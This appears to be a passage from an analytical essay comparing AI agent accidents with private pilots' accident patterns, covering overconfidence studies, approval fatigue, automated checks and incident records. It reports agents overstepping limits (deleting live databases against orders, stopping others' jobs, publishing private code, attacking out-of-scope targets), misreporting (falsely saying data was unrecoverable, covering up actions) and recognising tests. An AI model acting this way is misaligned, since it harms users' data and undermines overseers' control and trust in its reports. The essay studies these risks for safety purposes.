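Part of the overconfidence depends on how researchers ask. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct, the share of failed solutions it rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct fell from 72 percent to 45 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex, though, lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so it got no better at telling them apart.

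A pilot flying toward her destination keeps getting new information, and so does an agent partway through a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer tasks. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell during 97 percent of tasks, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The results may differ because Barkan's team asked the agent doing the work for the estimate, while Kaddour's team asked a second agent that was watching it. Neither study found that estimates made later in a task reliably warned of failure.

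Craig's explanation also requires that a pilot's confidence determine which flights they attempt. Barkan and colleagues tested the equivalent for AI agents in a simulated business. They offered a model nine contracts, one at a time. If it accepted a contract, it earned a dollar for solving a programming task and lost a dollar for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that could tell which tasks it would solve would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer.

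The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances, but they did badly because those estimates were too high. After some failures, the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned considerably more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth offer. All the models still overestimated their chances at the end. More capable models usually learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

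The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less overconfident. Overconfidence shrank within one company's models on short tasks, but not reliably on longer tasks or in other companies' models. Neither study includes the much more capable models released since early 2026.

Neither study found weak agents to be modest either, though a peak among moderately capable agents would require it. In practice, users hold back by not giving weak agents important work, so if overconfidence produces a peak, it may be users' overconfidence in the agent rather than the agent's overconfidence in itself.

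### Accident numbers and use

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by programming agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. If use doubled while accidents per task stayed the same, the number of accidents would double. Newspaper readers who saw accidents rise as models became more capable might blame the capability.

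Like Craig's accident counts, public records of AI incidents don't measure exposure. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, is based on news coverage and classes the deletions as an incident because people suffered real losses. It doesn't estimate how many tasks the model completed without deleting anything.

AI companies have the usage counts needed to calculate incident rates, but they rarely publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, reports "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use but not the number of sessions. It does give a rate for one kind of misbehaviour: automated monitoring found clear cases of early versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A rate of one in a million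 would still produce about ten cases in ten million transcripts.

Counting tasks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because tasks vary in length as flights do. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, gives figures from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent that works for 45 minutes has far more chances to do something harmful than one that works for 45 seconds, so a rising accident rate per task could be due to longer tasks alone.

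### Abler agents on riskier tasks

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour best matched what the company intended, but also as the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places. This greater scope can "more than cancel out an increase in caution".

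This is the harder-flights explanation applied to AI. Suppose a new model attempts a tenth as many harmful actions as the old one on any given risky task, but users give it risky tasks 15 times as often. Averaged over all its tasks, the new model would then have 50 percent more accidents from risky work.

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview is more careful includes a simulated test in which an agent has to finish a difficult job under time pressure, with no person to consult and a destructive shortcut available. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3 percent of runs and gave up too early in another 0.5 percent, the best result among the five models and versions tested. In real use inside the company, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's. Another early version published a user's internal code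 on a public website.

The 0.3 percent figure is for the final version, while nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, which did worse on the test. Anthropic says that even these early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model. Elsewhere it attributes the higher rate of incidents mainly to wider use, but partly to slightly worse behaviour in the early versions. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the second means that the early versions behaved worse than the final one.

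"Wider use" also combines several explanations. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview says people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one. More tasks, harder tasks and less supervision may all have contributed, and the company has published no figures that separate their effects.

Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the NTSB's comparison of pilots in the same weather. Researchers took transcripts of real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point, and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 take the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original transcript. Like the NTSB's method, the test can't detect differences in how often the models get into such situations, which is what the guide comparison is about.

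Later models haven't been consistently more careful in the same kind of test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as slightly behind Mythos Preview on its behavioural tests but ahead of most earlier Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks, though the absolute rates remained low. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

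Two models are too few to show how the rate changes with capability. Their results are compatible with a rate that keeps rising with capability, has just passed its peak, or depends on something else. Astra and Sol also differ in their training, which could move the rate in either direction.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, after it had disclosed several incidents. A rating can rise because a model behaves worse or because its developers learn more about earlier behaviour, so the increase alone doesn't show the cause.

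### What approval catches

Removing supervision should raise the accident rate by an amount that depends on how much the supervisor was catching. If approval stops a share *q* of harmful actions, removing it multiplies accidents by

1 / (1 − *q*)

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

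Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action, stopped 937 of the same commands.

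The formula gives the effect of removing each kind of check:

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped | Increase in accidents if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 1.05 times |
| Human, all sessions | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Human, early in a session | about 17% | 1.2 times |
| Automated check | 89% | 9 times |

By these figures, approving actions gives a user very little protection, so she loses very little by stopping. The comparison with student pilots assumes an instructor who actually cancels flights. The testers may have been less alert than people working on their own projects, since a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default from August 2026. It extended the change to most of its apps in an October update.

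The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not accident rates, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Both groups also had some form of supervision. The comparison leaves out sessions that began in a mode that skips approval altogether, which made up about a quarter of interactive sessions and would be the best test of the prediction.

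A student pilot stops flying with an instructor on a single day, but users give up approval gradually. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users in Anthropic's earlier study let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, the figure passes 40 percent by about 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, rising from 5 percent of its turns at the start to about 9 percent. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

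That trend may not show how individual users change. Like pilots who quit, people who found the agent unreliable may have dropped out long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users behind. The study notes that the default settings required approval of every action, so some users may have changed the settings to suit preferences they already had. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, also reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

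A gradual loss of supervision wouldn't produce a jump in the accident rate. It could produce a hump if users relax their supervision faster than agents improve, but testing that would require accident rates at each level of user experience, which nobody has published. The change of default on a single day in August 2026 was closer to a checkride, although for most users an automated check replaced the human one.

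### Withdrawn models

Suppose two models each handle half a million tasks. One has 3 accidents per 10,000 tasks and the other has 1, so the average is 2 and there are 200 accidents. If the company withdraws the worse model and its users move to the better one, the average falls to 1 and the accidents to 100, even though neither model has become safer.

Users become safer when their tasks go to a better model, whereas the pilots who keep flying don't become safer because riskier ones quit. But the falling average accident rate isn't evidence that agents learn from experience, or a reason to expect the better model's own rate to keep falling.

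Mythos Preview's record includes something like a change of category, because nearly all its significant incidents involved early versions that Anthropic had replaced. The final version therefore appears to have caused almost none. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Anthropic changed the training several times in response to what it saw. But the final version also had less time to cause incidents before Anthropic published the card in April.

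Models are often replaced before they build up much of a record. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces another successor. Companies also hold models back for reasons unrelated to accidents, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Such decisions change which models appear in public accident records and can raise or lower the average.

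### Where the comparison with pilots fails

Pilots usually become more capable as they log hours, but a released version of a model ordinarily keeps the same abilities however many tasks it performs. An agent can learn a little within a session, as the Sonnet models did over nine contracts, but it usually starts the next session without that experience. We could therefore learn little about capability from a chart of agents' accidents by hours of use, and agents have no equivalent of the pilots' 50-to-350-hour band.

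The user does accumulate hours, though, and becomes more or less skilled at judging what the agent can do. In some ways the user is like the pilot, and the agent is like an aircraft that gets faster with every new model. If users have a dangerous period, it might come after they trust the agent enough to stop checking its work and before they have seen it fail badly.

AI agents have no equivalent of the checkride, the flight test that ends a student pilot's supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision separate from its capability. A developer can give a weak agent full control of a computer or require approval for everything a strong one does. A study comparing accidents among agents of different capability would therefore be misleading unless it also recorded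 their permissions.

Copies of a model share the same faults. If 1,000 private pilots meet the same cloud, some will turn back, but 1,000 copies of one model facing the same situation may all make the same mistake. Different companies' models may share faults too. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks before starting them, all three made the same prediction for 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Consulting several agents may therefore add much less safety than consulting several pilots.

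A thousand runs of one model can measure its accident rate precisely, but because the runs share the model's faults, they show little about how accidents vary with capability. A thousand flights by one pilot would likewise show little about the effect of experience. The relevant sample size is the number of models, and most published comparisons include fewer than a dozen, often from one company.

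An agent doesn't die in its own accident. This difference has little effect on selection, because deaths remove few pilots. It matters more for caution, because a pilot who flies into cloud risks her own life, while an agent that deletes a database harms someone else. The models in Barkan's experiment still avoided some risks, and became more cautious after losing simulated money, so an agent can act cautiously with nothing of its own to lose. An agent's accident also usually leaves a complete transcript, unlike a fatal crash.

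Developers can also train caution directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, gives scores for avoiding destructive actions that rise from 66 to 76 to 88 percent, which means the failure rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

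Training can change an AI agent's caution faster than anything can change a pilot's. Two equally capable agents can have very different accident rates because their developers rewarded different behavior, and a later model can be less cautious than its predecessor, as GPT-5.6 apparently was. Even if accidents peaked at some level of capability among today's agents, different training could move or remove the peak in the next generation.

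### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a company whose service writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. By his public account, the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

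Lost supervision fits the case best, although it isn't clear that anyone ever had to approve the agent's commands, so there may have been no supervision to lose. No person or technical barrier stopped the agent from deleting live data, and Lemkin's order to stop was only an instruction in words. Replit responded by adding a barrier, not by making the agent more skilful. That doesn't prove the cause, since companies often choose the quickest fix. An approval request might not have helped much if Lemkin had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, though he may well have been more alert, having just forbidden changes.

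The harder-tasks explanation partly fits. Building a small application isn't especially difficult, but the agent could reach a live database, which made an ordinary mistake more damaging, just as a flight over mountains is more dangerous than the same flight over fields.

There is little evidence that the agent was overconfident. It wrongly said that the data was beyond recovery, but nobody had asked it beforehand how likely it was to succeed, so we can't compare its confidence with its success rate. When later asked to explain itself, it wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

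Exposure and selection can't explain why one particular accident happened. Lemkin had used the agent heavily for more than a week, which gave it more chances to go wrong, but nobody knows how many other Replit users did the same without losing anything.

Similar accidents happened a year later with a much more capable model. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases from July 2026. In one, a screenshot shows the agent reporting that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared a database. In the other, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. He acknowledged that he had let the agent run in full-access mode.

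Shumer's case fits lost supervision more closely than Lemkin's, because Shumer had chosen the mode that removed the safeguard. But the model's disposition probably contributed too. According to eWeek, OpenAI had already warned in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model could be too persistent and could treat any action as allowed unless it was explicitly forbidden. Combining that tendency with full access to a computer is more dangerous than either alone, since *p* and (1 − *q*) multiply.

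### The missing experiment

No published study measures accidents per task across many levels of agent capability while holding the tasks and permissions fixed. Barkan and colleagues compared capability with confidence but didn't count accidents. Anthropic's simulated test counted destructive actions, but only for its own models and without varying the permissions. Its study of human approval varied the supervision but used the same dangerous commands whatever the agent's ability.

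The experiment would give models of widely differing ability the same tasks, some routine and some with a tempting destructive shortcut. Each model would do every task with a human approving its actions, with an automated check, and with no supervision. If accidents per task were highest for moderately capable models, that would support overconfidence as the explanation. If accidents fell steadily with capability in the experiment but not in real use, harder tasks or weaker supervision would be the better explanation.

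The experiment would have to be large because destructive actions are rare. Distinguishing a rate of 0.3 percent from one of 0.6 percent takes about 7,800 runs per group, so testing eight models under three kinds of supervision would take around 187,000 runs. A large AI company could do that many, except for the runs that need human approval. It could study human approval with far fewer runs by inserting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did. Eight models would still be a small sample for locating a peak.

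Simulated tests may also understate the risk of accidents when AI agents do real work. External testers gave Mythos Preview opportunities to undermine safety research and reported that in 12 percent of runs it raised the possibility that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. Pilots may do the opposite and take more risks in simulators than in the air.

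Companies could learn some of this from records they already have. They could compare each serious accident with several accident-free sessions that had a similar task and the same permissions, as the NTSB did with flights in the same weather. They could also calculate the accident rate per session for users with 10, 100 and 750 past sessions. Because they know how much every user does, they could chart how the accident rate changes with experience, which no one has been able to do for private pilots.
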